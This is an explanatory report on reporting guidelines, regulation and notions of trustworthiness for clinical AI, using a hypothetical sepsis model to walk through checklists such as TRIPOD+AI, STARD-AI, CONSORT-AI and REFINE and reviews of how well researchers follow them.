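# Reporting guidelines and regulation for clinical AI: what they require and whether they produce trustworthy systems

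## What are these guidelines and rules, and what does trustworthy mean?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning, including language models, to inform or carry out diagnosis, prognosis, treatment or monitoring. Two main kinds of rule apply to it. Reporting guidelines are voluntary checklists of what researchers should disclose when they publish a study of such software. Regulation is the law and official guidance that sets what companies may sell and, sometimes, how hospitals may use it. Statements of ethical principle also exist, but they mostly describe an aim without specifying how developers should achieve it. That aim is usually called "trustworthy AI", though people often mean different things by the phrase.

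Clinical AI software varies widely. Image readers, for example, take a scan and return a classification or a marked region. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial of one such reader that randomised 105,934 women. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. HealthDay (2026) reports that 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI had cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This met the trial's aim of showing that the AI-supported method was no worse.

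A risk score instead uses the hospital record, combining a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a probability that the patient will, for example, develop sepsis in the next few hours. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. It often runs in the background for every patient on the ward, without anyone requesting a prediction.

A language-model assistant answers questions in ordinary prose, for clinicians or directly for patients. Its performance depends heavily on what the user types. Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026) describes a test of 21 models that failed to suggest the right set of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time when given only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms. With examination findings and laboratory results, accuracy rose above 90%. In another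 study it covers, chatbots alone reached the right answer almost 95% of the time, but people using those chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without one. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that after researchers found that ChatGPT misjudged how long patients could wait for care, OpenAI replied that the study did not represent real use. Outsiders can assess that reply only if the researchers published who asked the questions, exactly what they asked and which version of ChatGPT answered.

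### Who writes the rules

Researchers write reporting guidelines for other researchers. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) defines a reporting guideline as a checklist, flow diagram or explicit text, developed by an explicit method, that guides authors in reporting a specific type of research. The need for them was clear well before clinical AI. The paper cites a check of 80 trials and reviews, in which 41 of the original articles described the treatment too poorly for a doctor to reproduce it.

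Moher and colleagues lay out 18 steps for making a guideline. A small executive group reviews the literature for existing guidance, evidence of what published papers leave out, and evidence about sources of bias. It then runs a Delphi survey, in which experts rate candidate items over several rounds of questionnaires and the organisers revise the questionnaire between rounds. For the guideline on abstracts of randomised trials, the organisers invited 109 people to rate 27 items over three rounds. At most about 30 people (statisticians, clinicians, journal editors, perhaps a patient representative) then meet to debate which items belong in the minimum set. A writing group drafts the checklist, pilots it and publishes an explanation of each item. Based on 2010 figures, the process cost at least about Can$120,000.

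In practice, guideline development is often less rigorous. For *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, a guideline for reviews that do not pool their results statistically, the team invited 91 people to the Delphi survey, but only 44 answered the first round and 32 the last. *Methodology and reporting quality of reporting guidelines*, a review of 60 guidelines that had appeared since 2010, found that few had followed the recommended steps. Only 37% of the development groups had searched for existing guidelines, and more than 30% reported no consensus process.

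Legislatures and agencies write regulation, which is legally binding. It applies mainly to manufacturers, but it also gives some duties to the hospitals that use their products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies medical device law to some clinical AI software. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the European Union, AI that counts as a medical device must comply with both device law and the AI Act.

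Ethical principles come from expert groups, professional societies and international bodies such as the World Health Organization, which published six for health AI in 2021. There is no fine for ignoring them, but they can be incorporated into legislation. Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act, for example, repeats the seven requirements that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. A recital is part of a law's explanatory preamble, so it gives the requirements some weight in interpreting the Act but does not make them legal duties.

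### Trusted and trustworthy

Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a system too much or too little. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) calls trust "warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and uses "unwarranted distrust" for people's reluctance to rely on a trustworthy system. Unwarranted trust is the more worrying error, and it is easy to produce. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

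The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that organisations should try to demonstrate trustworthiness rather than increase trust. The statistician David Spiegelhalter applied this argument to medical algorithms in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018). The PHG Foundation (2023), a health policy think tank, calls it "pernicious" to seek trust where trustworthiness is absent. Yet much writing on clinical AI, including the paper by Starke and colleagues, starts by treating low user trust as an obstacle to adoption. On O'Neill's view this is the wrong starting point, because users are right to have little trust in a poor system.

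Some philosophers object to calling software trustworthy because it makes no commitments, so, like a bridge, it can fail but cannot betray anyone. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* reports the philosopher Joshua Hatherley's conclusion that an algorithm can be reliable but neither trusted nor trustworthy. The same paper offers a reply drawn from Ferrario and colleagues, that trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. Goisauf and colleagues are closer to Hatherley. They concluded from a workshop of 14 academics that trust ultimately centres on people and institutions, not on tools alone.

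A workable definition that covers most of this is that a system is trustworthy if it deserves reliance because it is safe, effective, fair and accountable in actual use, whether or not people trust it. Accountability has to rest with people and organisations, such as the manufacturer or the hospital, because a model cannot answer for an error.

The best-known attempt to spell out such a definition is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group set seven requirements:

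- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and supervise the system;
- technical robustness and safety, including accuracy, security and a fallback plan;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency about the data, the system and its limits;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability, including audits and redress.

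In 2020 the group turned these into a self-assessment checklist for AI of any kind. The medical counterpart is *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, BMJ, 2025), in which 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommendations under six principles and a general heading. Unlike reporting guidelines, it gives guidance on building and running a tool.

| FUTURE-AI principle | What a tool should do | Can one measure it? |
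|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Perform equally well across groups of patients | Yes, by comparing error rates between groups |
| Universality | Work outside the place where developers built it | Yes, on external datasets and at several sites |
| Traceability | Come with documents, logs, audits and assigned responsibilities | Mostly as present or absent |
| Usability | Let users reach a clinical goal efficiently and safely | Partly, through user tests and clinical trials |
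| Robustness | Keep its accuracy when inputs vary | Yes, through stress and repeatability tests |
| Explainability | Give clinically meaningful reasons for its output | Partly, through computational checks and user studies |

The European requirements also differ in how easily they can be measured. Robustness and non-discrimination can be quantified. For oversight, transparency and accountability, an assessor can confirm that a mechanism exists, but showing that it works is much harder. Societal well-being can barely be measured.

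Even the measurable principles have no thresholds for passing. Lekadir and colleagues want performance across subgroups to be "at least highly similar" but give no figure. They "highly recommend" that developers of deployable tools test for bias, but only where data on patients' attributes exist. They merely "recommend" collecting those data, so a developer who never records ethnicity has little to test.

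### Measuring performance

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

The sensitivity and specificity a system needs depend on its task. Starke and colleagues discuss chest X-ray software that reached 99.8% sensitivity but only 36.4% specificity on about 10,000 Finnish images. The software automatically writes the report for images it classes as normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. Missing an abnormality is the more serious error in this task, and the low specificity means only that radiologists still read nearly two-thirds of the normal images.

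A doctor who sees an alarm wants a different number: the chance that this patient really has the disease. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of patients tested who have the disease:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Take software with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 1,000 patients in each of two settings.

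| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Share of all-clears that are right | 95% | 99.5% |

The software is identical in both columns, but two in three of its alarms are right in a specialist clinic and only one in seven in general practice, where staff may well start to ignore them. A paper that reports "80% sensitivity, 90% specificity" without describing the patients leaves out what a hospital most needs to know. The real situation is usually worse than the table shows, because sensitivity and specificity also change between settings. For example, advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, and specialist clinics see more of it.

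The same arithmetic complicates fairness. The metrics that Lekadir and colleagues list include statistical parity, which holds when the software flags the same share of each group, and equalised odds, which holds when sensitivity and specificity are the same in each group. If the two columns were two groups of patients at one hospital, the software would satisfy equalised odds exactly but fail statistical parity, because it would flag 24% of one group and 11% of the other. When disease rates differ between groups, no software can meet both standards unless its alarms carry no information about who has the disease, so developers who claim fairness have to specify which kind they mean.

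For software that returns a probability, calibration also matters, meaning that predicted risks should match the rates at which events occur. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. The common summary of ranking, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it. Doubling every predicted risk would not change the AUC, but it would change treatment decisions a great deal.

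External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. It guards against overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Setting aside some patients from the same hospital is a weaker test, since they share that hospital's scanners, coding habits and case mix. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), a review of 46 frameworks, most of them reporting guidelines, found that only 11.4% addressed both independent external data and study design, and only 15.9% covered measures that depend on prevalence, such as predictive values or calibration.

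### From disclosure to redesign

If rules of these kinds improve systems, they probably do so in four steps: disclosure, scrutiny, consequence and redesign. For example, the developers of a risk score disclose in their paper that they tested it at one specialist hospital. A competent reader sees the problem. A journal then rejects the paper, a general hospital declines to buy the score, or a regulator restricts the uses for which the company may sell it. In response, the developers recalibrate the model and test it on the kinds of patients they had left out. A different party acts at nearly every step, and any of them can fail to. Developers may also fix the flaw in advance if they expect somebody to catch it.

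Reporting guidelines call for disclosure, but they do not bind the people they rely on to scrutinize what is disclosed. Moher and colleagues hope that peer reviewers, editors and funders will use the checklists. Without such readers, a bad model can be fully reported and still go unchallenged. The PHG Foundation warns that transparency often results in mass disclosure that disregards the audience. Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI*, try to address this with an "AI Product Passport", software that records a model's data, training and test results and exports different versions for clinicians, developers and regulators. Their evidence includes live polls of 21 workshop participants, which can show that people want such a document but not that anyone would reject a model because of one.

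Regulators enforce their rules by refusing to let a product onto the market. They can demand files that the public never sees, so public disclosure matters less here. How effective a rule is depends on what evidence the regulator accepts and how often it acts. Authorisation shows that a product met the regulator's test, which may be much narrower than testing whether the product deserves to be relied on in a particular ward.

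Ethical principles are meant to change the design of systems directly, and they rely on developers being willing to make those changes. FUTURE-AI is far more specific than most such documents, but no one is assigned to check that developers follow it. Its experts considered recommending that third parties carry out the clinical evaluations, but dropped the idea as impractical at scale, especially where resources are short.

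## What do the reporting guidelines ask researchers to disclose?

Each of the main reporting guidelines covers one kind of study, so a single system may need several of them as it moves towards clinical use. Suppose a team at a teaching hospital wants to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour, their model uses each ward patient's vital signs and blood results to estimate the chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The team builds and tests the model on old records, compares its alarms with doctors' diagnoses, tries it on one ward and finally runs a randomised trial. They would use the following checklists.

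| What the team reports | Guideline | Number of items | Older checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model and testing it on records | TRIPOD+AI (2024) | 27, or 52 with subitems | TRIPOD 2015 |
| Comparing alarms with diagnoses | STARD-AI (2025) | More than the 30 in STARD 2015 | STARD 2015 |
| First use on a ward | DECIDE-AI (2022) | 17 on AI and 10 generic | None |
| Plan for the trial | SPIRIT-AI (2020) | 15 on top of SPIRIT | SPIRIT |
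| Results of the trial | CONSORT-AI (2020) | 14 on top of CONSORT | CONSORT |

### Building the model

TRIPOD, the checklist for studies of prediction models, dates from 2015, when most such models were regression equations that a paper could print in full. It had 22 main items, or 37 with subitems, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a version that covers both regression and machine learning, and told authors to stop using the old one. Studies of prediction models are common, and researchers published at least 731 on covid-19 alone in the first year of the pandemic.

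Several items cover the model's intended use. The team must state who will use the model and at what point in a patient's care, define the outcome and the time horizon, and explain how they chose the alarm threshold. Defining the outcome matters a good deal for sepsis, which doctors have defined in more than one way. These details also let a reader check whether the alarm would come early enough to change anything.

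Under item 27a, researchers describe how anyone running the model should handle missing or low-quality data. For example, lactate, a blood marker that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, is often missing because nobody ordered the test. The software might then give no score, reuse yesterday's result or fill in a normal value. Filling in a normal value could hide how sick a patient is, and a hospital cannot tell which of these the software does unless the researchers explain it. Under item 27b, they also state whether users must handle the inputs themselves and how much expertise that takes.

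Fairness is the biggest addition. Collins and colleagues list 12 of the 52 subitems as dealing with it, from known health inequalities in the introduction to limitations in the discussion. The most useful is probably item 23a, which calls for performance results for key subgroups, with confidence intervals. Suppose the sepsis model catches 80% of cases overall. If four in five cases occur in one ethnic group, the model could be catching 85% of cases in that group and only 60% in everyone else. The item on fairness methods is weaker because researchers describe "any approaches" they used, so a team that used none has little to write.

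The checklist also has a new section on open science, covering the study protocol, registration, data and analysis code. Here too, authors can comply by stating that something is missing, for example that they prepared no protocol. Under a separate item, authors should give other people a way to run the model on new patients, whether through a formula, code or an online interface, and should declare any restrictions. An interface doesn't reveal the inner workings of a commercial model, but it lets another hospital test whether the model works on its own patients.

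Collins and colleagues write "evaluation" instead of "validation" because "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A model that does well in one hospital may not do well in another. They therefore ask researchers to report how the patients used for testing differed from those used for development in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. Readers would then know if the sepsis team had trained its model on intensive care patients and tested it on a general ward.

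TRIPOD+AI followed the recommended procedure closely. It started from 65 candidate items and went through two Delphi rounds. Of the 200 people who answered the second round, only one was in Africa. An item on patient and public involvement got 69% support, below the 70% threshold, but the steering group kept it for discussion and it made the final list.

### Comparing alarms with diagnoses

STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy studies, which compare a test with a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease. Forecasting sepsis six hours ahead is strictly prediction, but STARD-AI becomes relevant if the team also wants to use the software to detect sepsis that patients already have. The two guidelines overlap, since TRIPOD+AI also covers diagnostic models.

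The older checklist, STARD 2015, has 30 items, and more than 200 journals endorse it, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity*. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published the AI version, STARD-AI, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI adds emphasis on where the dataset came from, how it was labelled and processed, how the algorithm was developed, whether it was evaluated externally, and fairness.

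For sepsis, labelling may be the most important of these. The team could take its diagnoses from billing codes, which staff enter for payment after the patient has gone home, or have two doctors read every patient's notes. The same software could look excellent against one standard and mediocre against the other. If a paper doesn't report how the team labelled cases, readers comparing two products might mistake a difference in how sepsis was defined for a difference between the products.

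The recent study *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* includes a statement that it adheres to STARD-AI's "core principles". The statement gives the metrics, the type of model and the number of patients, 25 with each of two liver cancers. Fifty patients is very few, and the researchers chose the even split, so the predictive values would not carry over to a clinic where one cancer is much more common than the other. The researchers also resampled their data 1,000 times to check robustness, but resampling reuses the same patients. A careful reader can identify these weaknesses from the statement, as the guideline intends, but disclosing them doesn't correct them.

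### First use, then a trial

DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when clinicians first use a system in real care, usually on a small scale, and the model can first affect patients. It has no direct non-AI predecessor. It contains 17 AI-specific items, divided into 28 subitems, and 10 generic items. Its scope includes safety and human factors, meaning how people work with the system.

Measuring a model's accuracy on old records shows almost nothing about human factors. Nurses might silence the sepsis alarm because it goes off during every shift change. Doctors might give antibiotics to everyone it flags, or wait for the alarm before acting on their own suspicions. Any of these could make an accurate model useless or harmful, and a small study can detect them before a trial exposes thousands of patients to the model.

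For the trial itself the team writes two documents. SPIRIT-AI applies to the protocol, which sets out the plan in advance, and CONSORT-AI to the report of the results. Having both lets readers check whether the researchers measured what they had promised to measure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives the number of AI-specific items as 15 for the protocol and 14 for the report, and singles out four subjects among them:

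- **Algorithm version.** If the team retrains the model halfway through, the trial has tested two products, and its result may describe neither of them. A hospital that later buys a third version needs to know that too.
- **Handling of input data.** Laboratory results arrive late on busy wards. The trial's result depends on what the software did in the meantime.
- **Human-AI interaction.** An alarm that pages a doctor who has to respond is a different treatment from a number in the corner of a screen, even if the model behind both is identical.
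- **Analysis of errors.** Missed cases may have something in common. A sepsis model that leans on temperature could miss patients whose immune systems are too weak to produce a fever, and an overall average would not show it.

Traditional trial checklists had little reason to cover most of this, because a drug stays the same during a trial and doesn't depend on the hospital's computer system. But in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026) note that few AI trials existed when experts wrote SPIRIT-AI. They add that the literature searches behind both AI guidelines used modern AI terms and may have missed older decision-support systems with similar risks.

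### Images

If the team had been reading chest X-rays instead of blood results, they would probably also have used CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging. It was published in 2020 and updated in 2024. *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* describes it as a 44-item checklist. The items include where the data came from, how the correct answer was defined and how the evaluation was designed.

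Some of CLAIM's content applies only to images. *AID-RT*, which proposes a documentation format for AI in radiotherapy, points to CLAIM's item on the image acquisition protocol, the settings and procedure that produced the scan. This information matters because a model can learn the look of one scanner's images and fail on another's. *AID-RT* also mentions CLEAR, a checklist for radiomics, the branch of imaging research that turns scans into large sets of numerical features.

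### Language models and agents

If the hospital adds a language model that reads nurses' notes and explains each sepsis alarm, TRIPOD+AI fits the new system poorly. Collins and colleagues write that they did not consider large language models when they developed the guideline, although they think many of its principles still apply.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, partly because of a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer. The answers also depend on the prompt, the text that the user or researcher sends. Companies sometimes update the models they host without changing their names, so the date when researchers sent their questions can matter as much as the product's name.

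TRIPOD-LLM (2025) extends the TRIPOD family to large language models. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes it as a checklist with different items for different study designs and tasks. A study of a model that summarises notes would report different things from a study of one that answers questions. Vinay and colleagues add that TRIPOD-LLM is for models that work with text, so it does not yet fully cover models that also read images.

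CHART (2025) is narrower and covers only studies of chatbots that give health advice. It would apply if the hospital tested a chatbot that told patients at home whether their fever was an emergency. Huo et al. (2025) developed its 12 items and methods diagram by surveying 531 stakeholders and meeting with a panel of 48.

The most detailed addition of 2026 is *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), published in February. It covers language models and other foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its 44 items fall into six sections: model specification, prompt design, control of randomness, dataset integrity, output evaluation, and implementation. Under the checklist, researchers report prompts as rigorously as code, including any context they gave the model. They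 also assess contamination, the risk that the test questions were already in the model's training data, because a model may then score well without being able to do the task being tested.

REFINE has some weaknesses, most of which its developers acknowledge. About 68% of the group that developed it worked on AI in radiology, and nobody outside the group tested the checklist before its release. The panel also filtered out very little. All 39 draft items passed the first Delphi round, as did all 13 items in the second. The final list has 44 items, five more than the draft, and researchers have to fill in all of them. Experts who rate items one at a time have little reason to reject any, since each looks worthwhile on its own.

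Researchers increasingly use one language model to grade another, and the 2026 primer recommends that they publish the prompts they give to the grading model. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) shows why this matters, because the apparent improvement in safety depended on which judge did the grading.

There seems to be no established reporting guideline yet for AI agents, which are systems that plan several steps and use other software to carry them out. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of such systems, cites TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and STARD-AI, none of which is specific to agents. REFINE probably comes closest, because it covers tool use, the retrieval of outside documents and the information the model retains within a session. If an agent could order a lactate test by itself, readers would also need to know which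 actions it may take without a doctor's approval and how often it took the wrong one. Researchers don't reliably report such details at present. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* found that most evaluations took place in simulations or laboratories and that studies rarely measured clinical outcomes or safety.

### Reporting a flaw and still having it

None of these checklists sets a standard for the model or the study. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI "is not a quality appraisal tool". Its item 11, for example, requires researchers only to describe how they handled missing data and give reasons for omitting any data.

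Say the sepsis team has records of 10,000 admissions. Of the 2,000 patients whose doctors ordered a lactate test, 300 (15%) developed sepsis, compared with 80 (1%) of the other 8,000. The team drops the 8,000 and fully satisfies item 11 by writing in the paper that it excluded patients without a lactate result because the model needs one.

The study is still badly flawed. Doctors order lactate mostly for patients they are already worried about, so the team trained and tested its model on people already suspected of having sepsis. The model's predicted risks will tend to be too high for the ward as a whole, where the true rate is 3.8%. The data also omit the 80 patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, whom an early warning could help most. The team could list this flaw among the limitations, as another item requires, without fixing it.

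Reviewers use risk-of-bias tools to judge whether methods like these could have distorted a study's results. The current tool for prediction models is PROBAST+AI (2025). According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, reviewers use it to assess a study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis, and whether the study applies to their question. A reviewer who used it on the sepsis paper would very likely object to the exclusions. For accuracy studies, reviewers use the QUADAS tools. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that reviewers may have to make several judgements about one study with QUADAS-3, because the study can contain several estimates relevant to their question.

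The two kinds of document depend on each other. If the team had not reported the lactate results, the reviewer would have had nothing to object to and might well have had to mark the risk of bias as unclear. Complete reporting makes bad studies easier to recognise, so a fully reported study can look worse than a vague one.

Some researchers would like reporting guidelines to assess the risk of bias as well. The ovarian cancer review criticises CLAIM for lacking a way to score that risk, and suggests adding a score for how fully authors address each item. But such a score would measure how much the authors disclosed, so the sepsis paper would get full marks on missing data.

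Bias tools are also imprecise. *AID-RT* describes a test in which six researchers independently applied TRIPOD and PROBAST to ten radiotherapy papers and agreed no better than chance. Both documents are meant for risk prediction, whereas the papers were about outlining organs and tumours on scans and planning treatment, so agreement would probably be better for a sepsis model. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of any single reviewer's verdict.

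### Too many checklists?

Counts of the guidelines differ. At least 26 for medical AI appeared between 2009 and 2023, 21 of them in 2020 or later. Vinay and colleagues found 27 from 2020 to 2025, counting only open-access papers in English. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* covers 46 frameworks, some of which are not reporting guidelines, from a search up to February 2026.

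These counts are rough. Vinay and colleagues misclassify PROBAST+AI as a reporting guideline and list it twice, once by itself and once with TRIPOD+AI. The review of 46 frameworks includes a study of whether authors follow guidelines, which is not itself a guideline. The two reviews also credit a checklist called CAIR to different authors. A doctor writing a first AI paper will probably find these documents even harder to tell apart than the reviewers did.

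Vinay and colleagues also graded the guidelines, and their grading has similar problems. They used AGREE II, a tool for assessing clinical practice guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment. As a result, they fault TRIPOD+AI for not clearly presenting the options for managing the patient's condition, something no reporting checklist would do. Their scores for rigour of development make more sense, because any guideline can be developed carefully or carelessly. CLAIM scored 29% on this, while TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI each scored 97% or more.

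The guidelines overlap heavily. The 26 published up to 2023 contained only 37 distinct items in total, and descriptions of the study design and the model's performance recurred often. Some of this overlap is deliberate. Collins and colleagues drew their candidate items from the original TRIPOD and eight other checklists, including CLAIM, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. Shared items do little harm if their wording matches, but when it differs slightly, researchers who follow two guidelines may have to report the same fact twice.

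The main argument against having so many guidelines is that they confuse researchers. For example, according to the supplement to the 2026 study of language-model judges, no single guideline covers a computer-only test of clinical language models, so the researchers adapted parts of DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and STARD-AI and marked the rest as not applicable. They were open about this, and the resulting checklist is reasonable, but they did not adapt TRIPOD-LLM, which exists for language-model studies. Differing accounts of TRIPOD-LLM's scope may be part of the difficulty. The primer describes it as covering many designs and tasks, while REFINE's developers describe it as a guideline for diagnostic and prognostic prediction. Having many guidelines also lets less scrupulous authors pick whichever checklist makes their study look best.

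The argument for specialised guidelines is that a general one would be either too vague or too long. A single checklist covering every kind of study would consist mostly of items that don't apply to a given one, such as temperature settings for a regression equation or image acquisition for blood tests, and authors would learn to skim it. Vinay and colleagues already list length as a possible barrier to using STARD-AI.

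This is a good argument for separate guidelines by type of study and type of data, but a much weaker one for separate guidelines by medical specialty. A sepsis model and a kidney stone model can be wrong in largely the same ways. STREAM-URO, for example, is a 26-item checklist for machine learning in urology, and its developers mapped its items onto TRIPOD. Specialty guidelines have also tended to come from a less rigorous process than general ones. A short supplement to a general guideline, containing the few items specific to the field, would seem to serve the same purpose.

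Researchers are still developing new guidelines. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines and keeps a library of them, lists several AI projects that began in 2026 in its register, *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*. One is for foundation models in gastrointestinal endoscopy. Another, CLAIRE, is for all diagnostic imaging and will combine a checklist with a score for reporting quality. Its entry cites the narrow scope of SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI to justify the project, but does not mention CLAIM, which has covered medical imaging since 2020.

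BRIDGE-AI, which also joined the register in April 2026, has a better case. It argues that existing guidelines each cover one study design or phase, while subjects such as subgroup performance, human oversight and drift after deployment apply to all of them. The sepsis team would notice this gap after its trial, because the five checklists in the table take the model only as far as a published trial. None focuses on the years of routine use that follow, when patients and equipment change and the model's accuracy may fall. BRIDGE-AI would cover that period. It is meant to be used alongside the existing guidelines, so the team would have a sixth checklist to fill in.

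## Do researchers follow the guidelines, and do reports improve?

Researchers partly follow the guidelines, often without mentioning them. Reviews of published studies report average adherence from 28% to 90%, although much of that variation comes from how reviewers score adherence. Several of the items authors most often omit directly concern safety. There is little evidence that reports have improved since the AI guidelines appeared, and trials in other areas of biomedicine suggest that just asking authors for a completed checklist achieves very little.

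### What authors report and what they leave out

The first results for randomised trials looked good. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI came out in September 2020. The median trial met 90% of the whole checklist and 86% of its 14 AI-specific items.

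Later reviews found less complete reporting. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found that 19 trials reported 65% of the AI-specific items. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports, nearly all on language models, with 24,150 participants in total. They split each item into yes-or-no questions taken from the text of CONSORT-AI and counted an item as fully reported only if a report satisfied every question. The reports met this strict standard for about 49% of the applicable items.

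The table shows the percentage of reports that satisfied selected items in each of the three reviews.

| What the report should contain | 65 trials, 2020–22 | 19 primary care trials, up to 2024 | 74 reports on generative AI, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| What the system outputs | 100% | 79% | 95% |
| How the system fitted into the trial setting | 98% | 100% | 28% |
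| How its output affected care | 100% | 74% | 51% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Analysis of the system's errors | 77% | 11% | 36% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 26% | 4% |
| Handling of poor-quality or missing input | 63% | 11% | 0% |

Authors almost always state what the system is for, and usually what it produces. They are much worse at describing what went into it, which version they used and how it failed.

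Two trials that name the same language model could still have tested different treatments. "GPT-4" alone could mean any of several models with different abilities. The system prompt, the standing instructions that researchers write for the model, can also differ, but only 20 of the 74 reports gave it, and CONSORT-AI does not ask for it. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation that varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. GPT-4o's leading diagnosis in emergency cases was right every time at a temperature of 0 but only 89% of the time at 1.0.

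Studies of prediction models have similar gaps. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored the reporting in 53 studies of models that predict covid-19 patients' outcomes. None justified its sample size. Of the 22 that used machine learning, 21 reported ethical approval and 19 discussed limitations, but only two fully described how they handled missing data and only one fully specified its model.

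Koçak and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, pooled earlier reviews that had scored 421 studies against CLAIM. The median study reported 68% of the applicable items. Eleven items were each absent from at least half of the studies, including the handling of missing data, the patients' characteristics, the precision of the accuracy estimates and any analysis of the cases the software got wrong.

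The sepsis team from the previous section would find much the same in its own field. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, found that 64 reported an AUC or its equivalent but only 38 reported calibration. Only three reported a prospective evaluation, on patients followed forward in time. The reviewers still rated overall reporting as good in 41 studies, so at least three of those 41 did not report calibration.

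### Why the scores disagree

In the table, the figures for the trial setting range from 100% down to 28%, but researchers' habits probably did not change that much. Ko and colleagues looked for hardware and software requirements, including basics such as an internet connection, while the other reviewers seem to have accepted a more general description.

Rules for partial credit can change a score by tens of percentage points. Ko and colleagues recalculated their results as the average share of questions satisfied, with the same reports and the same assessors. The figure for how researchers acquired and selected input data rose from 12% to 46%, and the figure for human-AI interaction rose from 34% to 69%.

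An all-or-nothing rule lowers reporting rates most for items with many parts. If authors answered each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would fully report a one-question item in 80% of papers but an eight-question item in only 17% ($0.8^8 \approx 0.17$). In the generative AI review, the item on the system's output has one question and the item on poor-quality input has eight, although some of the eight do not apply to every trial.

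Reviewers also treat inapplicable items differently. Suppose a trial reports eight of 14 items and omits two, and the other four do not apply. Martindale and colleagues counted inapplicable items as satisfied, which would give the trial 86%. Ko and colleagues excluded them, which would give 80%. Some reviews that use CLAIM simply count the items present, which would give 57%.

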